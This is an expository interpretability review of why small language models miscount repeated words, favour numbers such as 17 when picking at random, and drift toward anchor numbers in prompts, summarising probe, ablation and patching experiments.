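*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, May 2026) examines a wrong count that isn't a round number. When a prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears, Llama 3.2 1B answers 8. It also answers 8 when the word appears 9, 11, 12 or 15 times, although it correctly counts ten different words.

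Tokenization doesn't explain the error, because the list is exactly ten tokens long. The model's attention doesn't seem to be the problem either, since it spreads over the list about as evenly as in two larger Qwen2.5 models that count the apples correctly.

Venkatesh then trained linear probes to predict the number of apples from the state at the last token of the prompt. R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. The logit lens, by contrast, showed no numbers up to layer 12. At layer 13 the top number was 12. It was still 12 after the attention block of layer 14, but that layer's MLP block changed it to 8, and it stayed 8 in the later layers. The right answer, 10, was among the five highest-ranked tokens in the last layers, but 8 still ranked higher.

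Venkatesh concludes that the MLP block in layer 14, the third-last of the model's sixteen layers, overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong one. But the logit lens shows 12 as the leading number before this block for every list of 8 to 15 apples that Venkatesh tested. So even if the state at that point contains the right count, the output step would not have turned it into the right answer.

Venkatesh also switched the block off by setting its output to zero. The table shows the answers, along with those from a similar experiment on the larger Llama 3.2 3B.

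| Number of apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 MLP off | 3B, layer 26 MLP off | 3B, layer 26 MLP set to an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

When the block is switched off, the 1B model's answer changes to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 apples, and the model no longer answers correctly for 8 apples. It still answers 8 for 10 apples, the case in which the logit lens pointed to this block. The block influences the answer for longer lists, but other parts of the model must also make 8 more likely.

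The error depends on what the list repeats. With ten copies of "cat", "the", "a" or "X", the model again answers 8. With ten copies of the digit 1 or 0, it correctly answers 10, and with ten copies of 7 it answers 9. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the pull applies to words but not to digits. However, the answer for the list of sevens is also wrong, and a list of ones or zeros could make 10 more likely because 10 consists of those digits.

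### Separators and the larger Llama model

When asked to count ten repetitions of the word "apple" separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 3B answers 14, but it answers correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate them. The 1B model still answers 8 with commas, and adding commas to a list of ten different words changes its answer from the correct 10 to 14. The results conflict for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which also answers 8 with spaces. It answered correctly with commas in one experiment, but no separator helped in a later one.

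In the 3B model, no single block is responsible for the wrong answer. The logit lens first shows 14 at layer 11, but it soon disappears. It returns at layer 22, is replaced by 10 at layers 24 and 25, and comes back at the MLP block of layer 26, two layers before the end. That block raises the log-odds of 14 over 10 by 1.75 nats with spaces as separators and lowers them by 2.1 to 4.1 nats with the other separators, which is consistent with the model's correct answers for those separators.

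The wording of the question also matters. When Venkatesh asked "How many times does the word 'apple' appear" instead of telling the model to count, the model correctly answered 10. The layer 26 block still raised the log-odds of 14 by 1.06 nats, but this was not enough to change the answer. An increase of similar size can decide the answer when the question is worded differently.

The last column of the table gives the best evidence that information about the number of apples survives in the 3B model. For this column, Venkatesh replaced the output of the layer 26 block with its average from runs on lists of different words. The answers then increased with the number of apples and were never off by more than one. The average is the same for every list, so it contains no information about the number of apples in a particular list. That information must have reached the model's answer by another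 route, and the block's original output had been masking it.

The role of late MLP blocks varies between models. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP block, which corrected 20–25% of errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words in two Qwen2.5 models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In experiments on counting letters, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that late attention blocks can also lower the probability of the right count.

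It is still unclear why the models default to 8 or 14. If they were defaulting to common numbers, 10, the correct answer, would be more plausible. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for an explanation of that model's most common wrong counts. In a sample of 50,000 documents, the frequency of a number had a correlation of 0.66 with the model's accuracy on lists of that length. For lists of eight or more items, where most of the errors occur, the correlation was −0.12. The most common wrong number wasn't overrepresented in the data used to train the model on human preferences either.

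### Whether the probe reads the count or the length of the list

Venkatesh trained each probe for repeated words on only 13 prompts, one for each number of apples from 3 to 15, and tested it by leaving out one prompt at a time and predicting its count from the other twelve. As with the common words in Ait Hou and colleagues' lists, each additional apple makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may be measuring the prompt's length.

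Representing the length of a list can help a model count the items in it. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) explains that attention takes averages, and the average over a list doesn't change if the list is repeated. Without information about positions, a model therefore can't distinguish ten apples from twenty. A model that represents the list's length can combine it with the proportion of items that are apples to get the count. When every item is an apple, the length alone equals the count, so a probe could find the right number before the model has combined the two.

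One of Venkatesh's tests shows how to separate the number of apples from the length of the list. A list of nine apples and one banana has ten items, but the correct count of apples is 9. Qwen2.5 3B, which counts ten apples correctly, answers 10, as if it had counted all the items. Qwen2.5 7B answers 8, so it doesn't simply give the length. Venkatesh did not apply the probes to such lists, where a probe that reads the number of apples should return 9 and one that reads the length should return 10.

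Garcia used passages that mention cats and other animals, and varied the count independently of the passage's length. Linear probes still reached an R² above 0.99 in Qwen3 8B, which shows that a model can represent a count that can't be inferred from the passage's length. But these probes used the average state at the words being counted, whereas Venkatesh's used the state at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. For the Llama models, one could keep every list at twenty items, vary the number of apples from 3 to 15, and place them at random. If a probe at the last token still recovered the number of apples when the model answered 8, list length could not explain the probe's success.

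## Tracing preferred numbers when every answer is valid

When a model miscounts a list, its answer depends both on its evidence about the right count and on any bonus it gives to certain numbers. A request such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30" isolates the bonus, because all thirty answers are valid and the evidence favors none of them. If the model assigns a higher probability to 17 than to 23, the difference comes from the bonus.

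This bonus may have little influence on factual questions, because evidence can outweigh it. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time when asked for a random digit. But models almost always answered correctly when asked easy questions, such as which digit is the only even prime.

The bonus also changes with the request. When GPT-4o could see its previous answers, the share of its answers that were 7 fell to about 10%. Models often give round numbers when they miscount long lists, but instruction-tuned models avoid them when choosing freely. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's bonus for 100 in a free choice and subtract it from the model's scores on a counting question.

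### What instruction tuning changes

Ansari compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions by asking for a random integer between 1 and N. Fifteen pairs, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave usable answers. Ansari calculated the probability of every number and measured how far the result was from an even spread:

distance = ½ × sum of |P(n) − 1/N| over all n from 1 to N

This is the share of probability that would have to move to make all numbers equally likely. For a range of 1 to 30, it is 0 if the probability is spread evenly and 0.967 if the model always gives the same number. The table shows seven of the fifteen pairs.

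| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | Probability of 17, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 0.031 → 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 | 0.069 → 0.980 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 0.178 → 0.0004 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 | 0.093 → 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 0.041 → 0.074 |
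| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 0.038 → 0.190 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 0.057 → 0.070 |

The distance increased in all fifteen pairs, but the models didn't converge on the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Only three tuned models kept their base model's preferred number. The prompts differed slightly. The base models got two worked examples, and the tuned models got a chat request with the start of the reply filled in. Sampling settings can't explain the concentration, since Ansari calculated the probabilities before any sampling.

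Tuned models agreed more when the range was small. Ansari tested 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, with two formats for most models. The favourite number up to 10 was 7 in 28 of the combinations, but the most common favourite up to 100 was 42, in only 13. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared four tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on numbers from 0 to 10. All four favoured 7, which was already the base model's most common answer, though by a much smaller margin. Tuning may therefore strengthen an existing preference when the range is small, but the base model's favourite is a poor predictor of the tuned model's for larger ranges.

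The tuned models were alike in almost never giving the first or last number in the range, while base models gave these 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the numbers in between. Base models gave multiples of ten about as often as expected if every number were equally likely, while tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times as often. People may also avoid multiples of ten, which were the least popular choices in a survey described in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025).

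The near-even spread in several base models also suggests that they don't simply raise a number's probability according to how often it appears in the training text. Small numbers and round numbers are much more common there than 19, yet the base version of OLMo 2 gave 19 the highest probability, 0.045, compared with 0.033 for an even spread.

A model's favourite number can also hide other strong preferences. Jang and colleagues found that one tuned model gave 42 in 78% of its replies when asked for a number up to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

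### Finding a neuron that affects the choice

Ansari's results describe the output but not the computation that produces it. Huang and Liu looked for that computation in three related models: Qwen3-4B, its later version Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and Qwen3-8B. For numbers up to 30, the first two gave 17 a share of 0.79 and 0.82, respectively. Qwen3-8B gave 15 a share of 0.53 and 17 a share of 0.47. With Ansari's prompt and prefix, Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of 0.957, so a single model's preferred number depends on how researchers ask.

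A neuron's activation is the number by which the MLP block multiplies the neuron's stored vector. Huang and Liu searched the last quarter of the layers for neurons whose activation differed between requests for numbers up to 30 and requests with other upper limits, such as 40. They ranked these neurons by the estimated effect of that difference on the first digit, and separately by its estimated effect on the log-odds between 17 and the number the model chose for the other range.

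They then set the activation of each of the twenty best candidates to zero. They kept only the neurons whose removal did not change the most common answers for the ranges up to 10, 30 and 100. From these, they chose the one whose removal most increased the share of 17 among answers for the range up to 40. In Qwen3-4B, this was neuron 8172 in layer 29 (layers are numbered 0 to 35). Exploratory tests had already pointed to this neuron, so the search partly confirmed their result.

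For the main test, they wrote twenty new versions of the request for a number up to 40 and sampled 32 replies to each version that met their criteria. The table shows the share of replies that were 17.

| Model | Versions used | Unchanged | Neuron set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

As a control, they set 100 other neurons in each model to zero, one at a time. None raised the calculated share of 17 by more than 0.003. These neurons had stored vectors of similar length, but some may have had activations close to zero, in which case setting them to zero would change little. The control therefore shows that the effect is unusual, but not that the chosen neuron has more effect than equally active ones.

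In two of the requests for numbers up to 40, removing this neuron changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 23 to 17. Huang and Liu's explanation is that the neuron normally makes first digits of 2 and 3 more likely relative to 1, and that without it the rest of the model makes 17 the most likely answer. Calling it a neuron for or against 17 would therefore be misleading, and its effect also depends on the range. In the 2507 version, removing the neuron raised the share of 17 by 0.28 for numbers up to 35, but by only 0.03 for numbers up to 38 and not at all for numbers up to 45. In Qwen3-4B, removing it changed the answer for numbers up to 20 from 13 to 5.

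A test on 571 arithmetic problems, all with answers between 1 and 30, gives some idea of what happens when there is a right answer. Removing the neuron from Qwen3-4B changed the probability of the right answer by 0.0074 on average, and by more than 0.05 in 3.4% of problems. The largest change was 0.62. Many of the sensitive problems were equations on which two answers were nearly tied, and removing control neurons had similar effects on them. This fits the earlier point that a bonus matters most when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that this neuron has a special role in arithmetic errors.

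### Changes between and within leading digits

Changing 23 to 17 requires a different first digit, while changing 17 to 15 requires only a different second one. Huang and Liu separate these two kinds of change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities of all numbers before and after an edit. Let p(d) be the total probability of numbers that start with the digit d, and r(n | d) the probability of n among those numbers. Then:

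KL(q₁, q₀) = KL(p₁, p₀) + sum over d of p₁(d) × KL(r₁(· | d), r₀(· | d))

KL(q₁, q₀) = sum over n of q₁(n) × log( q₁(n) / q₀(n) )

The first term in the top line is the change between leading digits, and the sum is the change within them. A made-up example with three possible answers shows the difference.

| | 15 | 17 | 23 | Change between digits | Change within digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
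| Before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Edit A | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Edit B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Edit A makes 23 the favourite but leaves the ratio of 17 to 15 unchanged. Edit B makes 15 the favourite without changing the probability that the answer starts with 1, so a researcher who looked only at the first digit would miss it.

When the neuron was removed from Qwen3-4B, 99.6% of the change for numbers up to 40 was between leading digits. Huang and Liu also tried a smaller edit on eighteen requests for a number up to 30. They added 1.82 to the neuron's activation just before the answer, a quarter of the typical difference between requests for numbers up to 30 and up to 35. With this edit, 59% of the total change was within leading digits, but two requests accounted for 86% of that total. In one, the model's favourite number was still 23, and nearly all of the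 change was between leading digits. In the other, the favourite changed from 17 to 15, and nearly all of the change was within leading digits.

These percentages can hide large changes in log-odds, because KL gives little weight to unlikely numbers. In the request where the favourite changed, the log-odds of starting with 2 rather than 1 fell by 0.61 nat, more than the log-odds of 17 rather than 15, which fell by 0.42 nat. But numbers starting with 2 had a total probability of less than one in a million, so the larger change hardly affects the KL.

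The edit lowered the log-odds of 17 over 15 in all eighteen requests, by 0.28 nat on average, but changed the favourite in only one, the near tie described earlier, where 17 led 15 by 0.39 nat. In the other seventeen, the two numbers were at least 3 nats apart. An edit of similar size to a control neuron in the same layer raised these log-odds in every request, by 0.07 nat on average.

### Why an edit before the first digit affects the second

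In the request with the near tie, the model must pick one integer from 1 to 30, inclusive. Qwen3-4B writes the digit 1 first, with or without the edit. Huang and Liu stop the edit before the model processes this 1, so the visible text and the model's weights are then the same in both runs. Yet the unedited model next writes 7, giving 17, and the edited model writes 5, giving 15.

The difference comes from stored intermediate results. At every position, each attention block computes a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give to that position, and a value, which is the information they receive. The program stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The edit is in layer 29, so it changes the keys and values at the edited position in layers 30 to 35. When the model processes the 1, its attention blocks read these changed vectors even though the edit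 has ended.

To locate the effect, Huang and Liu replaced some of the stored vectors in the edited run with those from the unedited run. They also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block that each compute their own weights. The replacements were the heads' outputs when the values in layers 32 and 33 came from the unedited run. The table shows the log-odds of 7 over 5 after the first digit.

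| What they replaced in the edited run | Log-odds of 7 over 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.030 | 15 |
| Keys and values in layers 30–35 | 0.390 | 17 |
| Keys and values in layers 32–33 | 0.257 | 17 |
| Output of head 26 in layer 33 | 0.123 | 17 |
| Outputs of the other 31 heads in layer 33 | 0.004 | 17 |

The second row has to match the unedited run, because it restores everything the edit changed that later computation can read. The third row shows that layers 32 and 33 account for about 68% of the effect. In a separate test, the values mattered more than the keys.

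The answers alone would be misleading. All four replacements bring back 17 because the edited run is only 0.03 nat from a tie. In the opposite experiment, inserting the edited keys and values from layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered the log-odds by a similar amount, from 0.390 to 0.104, but the answer stayed 17.

### How later MLP blocks alter the effect

Replacing the output of head 26 raised the log-odds by 0.153 nat, about 4.5 times as much as replacing the outputs of all the other heads together. The difference is surprising because the two replacements changed the state by almost the same amount and initially had almost the same effect on the scores of 7 and 5.

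Huang and Liu suspected that the MLP blocks in the last two layers responded differently to the two changes, so they repeated both replacements while holding these blocks' outputs at their values from the edited run. All effects in the table are changes in the log-odds of 7 over 5, in nats.

| Replacement | Immediate effect | Final effect | Final effect with the last two MLP blocks held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
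| Head 26 | 0.022 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| Other 31 heads | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Holding the blocks fixed reduced the difference from 0.119 to 0.0025 nat. Late MLP blocks can therefore amplify a small change from an earlier layer. In some counting errors, they also seem to add a number of their own. Applying the output step directly to the state after layer 33, as the logit lens does, would miss this amplification and make the two replacements look about equally important.

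The blocks don't have fixed roles either. Huang and Liu used the recorded states to calculate how the effect would change if they held only one block fixed. For the other 31 heads, holding the layer 34 block fixed raised the effect from 0.034 to 0.062, and holding the layer 35 block fixed lowered it to 0.010. For head 26, holding either block fixed lowered the effect.

### How well the path carries over to other requests

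Huang and Liu chose the near tie because the answer changed there, so this case shows that such a path can exist but not how common such paths are. When they used a new request and a slightly stronger edit, the log-odds of 7 over 5 fell from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer remained 17. Head 26 again carried part of the effect.

Huang and Liu then wrote twelve more versions and decided in advance which to include. The model had to answer 17 without any edit, and the first digit had to remain 1 with the edit. Only one version qualified. Qwen3-4B answered 15 to five of the others and 23, 25 and 5 to one each, and it reached the length limit on the remaining three without choosing a number. In the version that qualified, holding the late MLP blocks fixed reduced the difference between head 26 and the other heads from 0.147 to 0.010 nat, but the answer again stayed at 17. The path may also exist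 in the other eleven versions, where they didn't test for it. The range of answers shows that Qwen3-4B's preference for 17 depends heavily on the wording. They traced this path only in Qwen3-4B, and all three models in the wider study belong to the same family.

Even if altering a neuron changes a model's answer, the neuron may normally have little influence on that answer. Earlier research had found a pattern in Gemma 2 2B's internal state that marks unfamiliar names. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, report that strengthening this pattern far beyond its usual range made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values that occur with real prompts had almost no effect.

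Huang and Liu ran a similar test on their neuron. Asking for a number with equal probability, instead of just a number, changed the output probabilities considerably. They copied the neuron's activation from one kind of request into the other and measured how far the output moved toward that of the request it was copied from, where 0 means no progress and 1 an exact match. The average was between 0.001 and 0.017 in the three models. In a related test, copying the whole state at layer 29 gave 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, while copying only the neuron's activation gave slightly negative results. Most of what distinguishes the two requests must therefore lie elsewhere in the state.

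The source of the preference for 17 is also unknown. Ansari suggests that the texts used for instruction tuning may contain human habits of choosing numbers, but did not test this. OLMo 2 would be a good model for such a test because its most common choice changed from 19 to 17 with tuning, and Ait Hou and colleagues have already searched some of its tuning data for an explanation of its wrong counts. One could remove requests to choose a number from the same data, tune the base model on the rest, and see whether 17 still becomes the most common choice.

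## Tracing the pull of a number in the prompt

When a model picks 17 from thirty valid numbers, the pull towards 17 comes from the model itself. Researchers can also create a pull by putting an irrelevant number, called an anchor, in the prompt. The answer then shifts towards the anchor, an effect called anchoring.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked inside four models to trace how a number in the prompt pulls their estimates toward it. The correct answer to one of their questions is 27 days, and the prompt first mentions a slot machine that shows either 15 or 49. The 15 tends to pull the estimate down, and the 49 tends to pull it up. If a model ignored the slot machine, each answer would have the same probability whichever number the machine showed.

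Newer models are also susceptible to anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases known from psychology. Only anchoring moved the models' choices in the same direction as people's. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect, although the test had only five anchoring scenarios.

### From an estimate to a choice between nine options

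Owusu and colleagues used 100 estimation questions from earlier anchoring research. They gave each question nine options, including the correct answer, the low anchor, the high anchor and values in between. The model answered with a letter, and the researchers read its preference from the letters' logits. In the control version, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the slot machine's number. The options may also act as anchors, but they were the same in every version of a question, so they can't explain a difference between versions.

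The researchers measured how far the anchor moves the average answer, and how much it helps its own option against the correct one:

shift = (expected value with anchor − expected value in control) / (largest option − smallest option)

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

Δm = m with anchor − m in control

Here m is the log-odds, in nats, of the correct option over the anchor option, so a negative Δm means the anchor option became more likely relative to the correct one.

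| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Δm, low anchor | Δm, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

If the options run from 15 to 49 days, a shift of 0.202 is about seven days and a shift of 0.023 is less than one day.

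The two measures can disagree. After a high anchor, Δm is more than four times as large in the tuned Llama model as in the base model, but the expected value moves only about half as far. This may be because a large change in log-odds between two unlikely options hardly affects the average. Across prompts with high anchors, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.73 and 0.75 in the base models but only 0.18 in the tuned Llama model. Changes in m are therefore a less reliable indicator of how that model's answers move.

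The pull also depends on the number of options. With nine options, both anchors moved the tuned Qwen model's expected value in the predicted direction on 66% of questions. With two options, this happened on 2%, and a high anchor lowered the expected value by an average of 42% of the range. A fixed bonus for any number that appears in the prompt would not produce this reversal.

### The connections that carry the effect

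To find out how the anchor reaches the answer, Owusu and colleagues compared the anchored and control runs. Testing every part of the network with a separate intervention would take too long, so they estimated the effects with a method called attribution patching:

estimated effect on m = (activation with anchor − activation in control) · gradient of m

The gradient measures how fast m changes with each entry of the activation. The method can score a whole component, such as an attention head or an MLP block, or a single connection, which is one component's contribution to a later one's input. A more accurate variant averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts.

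They then tested the estimates by running the control prompt, keeping the highest-ranked connections as they were, and replacing everything else with values from the anchored run:

recovery = (m with kept connections − m with everything replaced) / (m in control − m with everything replaced)

For example, if m is 3 in the control run, 1 with everything replaced and 2.6 with the kept connections, recovery is 0.8.

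Connections recovered the effect better than whole components. With the more accurate variant, recovery averaged over all set sizes was 0.92–0.97 for connections and 0.60–0.71 for components. This average mostly reflects large sets, so the results for the top 5% of connections are more informative. The next table shows those results for connections ranked on the same model and anchor, on the same model with the opposite anchor, and on the base or tuned counterpart with the same anchor. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing.

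| Model | Anchor tested | Same model and anchor | Opposite anchor | Counterpart model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
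| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the base models, connections found with low anchors work just as well for high anchors, and vice versa. Owusu and colleagues conclude that low and high anchors share much of their pathway. The evidence is weaker for the tuned models. In the tuned Qwen model, connections found with low anchors recover less than half of the effect of high anchors, while those found with high anchors overshoot the effect of low anchors by 74%. The paper's averages don't show such overshoots because they cap recovery at 1.

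Transfer between base and tuned models is less reliable, especially for low anchors. Yet the base and tuned versions share 64–66% of their top connections, almost as many as the two anchors share within a model (66–71%). A large overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a small set of connections will have the same effect in both versions.

The connections also lie at different depths, concentrated in the middle and late layers in Qwen and in the first half of the network in Llama. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, patched the tuned Llama model on ten questions and similarly found that activations at the anchor's own tokens mattered only before the middle layers. They therefore describe anchoring as shallow, but attention may have moved the number to later positions by the middle layers.

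Simple matching could explain a shared pathway. The anchor is always one of the options, so the model may find the option that shows the slot machine's number and raise the score of that option's letter. The same connections could do this for 15 and 49, even if the model's estimate of the number of days never changed.

### Scoring every percentage from 0 to 100

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, scored all 101 answers from 0% to 100% instead of printing options in the prompt. The prompts follow a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people what percentage of UN members are African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people given the number 10 and 45% among those given 65. Each prompt for the model contains a number from a spinner or a similar source, then a question about whether the true percentage is higher or lower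 than that number, and finally a request for an estimate.

Six older models answered five questions with the anchors 10 and 65, and again with other pairs also 55 points apart. The higher anchor raised the expected answer in 58 of the 60 comparisons. The increase ranged from 1.5 to 12 percentage points in Phi-2 and from 12 to 36 in Gemma 2B. Both exceptions were in Llama 2 7B, where the change ranged from −6 to +53 points.

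The same increase in the expected answer can come from very different probability distributions. After the anchor 65, Llama 2's expected answer was between 61.5% and 65.8% for all five questions. Judging by the published intervals, most of the probability was close to 65, so the model seems to have copied the anchor. Gemma's expected answer for South American countries rose from 23% to 52%, but its probabilities were then about as spread out as if every percentage were equally likely, which would give an average of 50%. The anchor may have made Gemma less certain without drawing it to 65 in particular.

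The models also seem to have had little knowledge of the correct answer. South American countries make up about 6% of UN members, but Llama 2's expected answer was 61% even after the low anchor. The results show that a number in the prompt can shift output probabilities a lot when that knowledge is weak, but not what happens when the model represents the value well.

### A changed value or a competing one

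An anchor could change the value in the internal state, so that the model represents something like 34 days instead of 27. Or it could leave the 27 unchanged and raise the probability of 49 at the output. Both can produce the same average answer, as this made-up example with five options shows.

| | 15 | 21 | 27 | 38 | 49 | Expected value | Log-odds of 38 over 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
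| No anchor | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 28.5 | −0.92 |
| Changed value | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 34.5 | 0.41 |
| Competing value | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 34.5 | −0.92 |

The expected value rises by the same amount in both cases, and 49 becomes more likely relative to 27, so neither of Owusu and colleagues' measures would distinguish the two cases. Their pathways don't distinguish them either, because they end at the output and would include both connections that change the value and connections that only favour the anchor.

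Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, have evidence that numbers in the prompt shift the represented value. They asked four Llama and Qwen models for facts such as the area of Sapporo, after eight examples with answers about other places or people. They then read a number from the state at the final question mark, using partial least squares probes like those of Heinzerling and Inui. To remove the influence of the correct answer, they used partial correlations:

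r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

Here x is the average of the example answers, y is the probe's reading and z is the correct answer. The readings shifted towards the examples' average. They were also related to the model's written answers, but less strongly, and this difference was greater in the larger models.

The examples in a prompt can be relevant to the answer, unlike a number from a slot machine. One published prompt lists four places with areas of about 120 to 135 and then asks for the area of Sapporo, which is about 1,120 square kilometres. A model unsure of Sapporo's area could reasonably infer that it is similar to the four listed.

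The probe may also have mixed two numbers that the state holds separately. Suppose the state contains a recalled value of 27 and a context value of 49, and the probe gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The probe then returns 31.4, although the recalled value is still 27. Takagi and colleagues' other results make this plausible, because their probes often picked up related properties. In one case, a probe trained on the year people started work predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did.

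The weaker link to the output also suggests that the shifted reading is not always the value the model uses. Takagi and colleagues did not intervene on the states, so they can't show that the shift causes the wrong answers. They show that numbers in the prompt affect the state, and Owusu and colleagues show that an anchor reaches the output through particular connections. It is still unknown whether the recalled value changes along the way.

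### A test that would separate them

Comparing the log-odds between options other than the anchor is an easy first check. In the example, a rise in the log-odds of 38 over 27 would suggest that the represented value has changed. The check isn't conclusive, because an anchor of 49 might also directly raise the scores of nearby numbers, by a smaller amount than 49 itself.

A better test would add a probe to Owusu and colleagues' design. Researchers would choose questions that the model answers correctly without an anchor, and train the probe on prompts with many different slot machine numbers. This would train the probe to read the answer regardless of the anchor. If the probe still returned the original answer, such as 27, for new questions with an anchor such as 49, the original value would have survived. If it failed on those questions but worked on control prompts, the anchor might have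 changed the value or made it harder to read.

An intervention could then test whether the probe's reading is connected to the answer. In the anchored run, the intervention would move the state along the probe's direction until the reading matched the control run, and m would be measured again. If m returned to its control value, the anchor would have worked by changing the represented value. If the reading was correct but the anchor option kept its advantage, the anchor would be competing at the output. Another test could restore the top connections to their control values and check whether the probe's reading changes together with m.

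The position of the anchor can also help show where its pull arises. If the slot machine sentence comes after the question, it can't affect any state within the question, because attention only reads earlier positions. A value recalled within the question would therefore be unaffected by the anchor. If the pull remained equally strong, it would have to arise at later positions.

### Copying the last number

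In anchoring, the answer often moves only part of the way toward the number in the prompt, whereas in copying the model writes that number exactly. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied copying at the end of written reasoning. After small models had solved GSM8K maths problems correctly, Liu added a wrong number to the end of their reasoning, just before the marker that introduces the final answer. The correct result was still in the text. The table shows how often, in percent, each model then gave the wrong number or the right one.

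| Words around the wrong number X | Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrong | Qwen2.5 1.5B, right | Llama 3.2 1B, wrong | Llama 3.2 1B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89.3 | 10.7 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| "should be X" | 77.0 | 11.0 | 84.6 | 13.7 |
| X alone | 44.8 | 54.9 | 26.0 | 70.9 |
| "Note: X" | 20.6 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 65.2 |

The wrong number is always in the last position, so position alone can't explain the copying. Both models copied it far more often when the wording presented it as an answer.

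Copying can also keep a model from using correct reasoning steps. When Liu left the intermediate steps correct but replaced the final result with a wrong number, Qwen was right 7.6% of the time and Llama 8.4%. When Liu cut off the reasoning before the result first appeared, accuracy rose to 39.9% for Qwen and 18.3% for Llama. Without any reasoning, it was 10.6% and 1.9%. The remaining steps therefore helped both models when there was no wrong result to copy. Liu did not probe the models' internal states, so it is unclear whether they computed the right answer but failed to write it, or never computed it.

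In Llama, this kind of copying seems to depend on a few attention heads. Switching off the five heads that attended most to the right answer reduced accuracy on unaltered reasoning from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. In Qwen, switching off the top five heads changed nothing, and the copying seems to be spread over many more heads.

Larger models copied the wrong number much less often. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct copied it 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on how far the number was from the right answer. Yet Owusu and colleagues found that these same two tuned models were susceptible to anchors, and Qwen showed the strongest effect of all the models. The results may differ because the right answer is in the text in Liu's experiment, whereas an estimation question requires the model to recall or infer it.

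### When it makes sense to follow a number

Following a number in the prompt is a mistake only if the number carries no information about the answer. If the model's own estimate and the number in the prompt have independent errors with standard deviations s and t, the best weighted average is:

estimate = (own value / s² + number in prompt / t²) / (1 / s² + 1 / t²)

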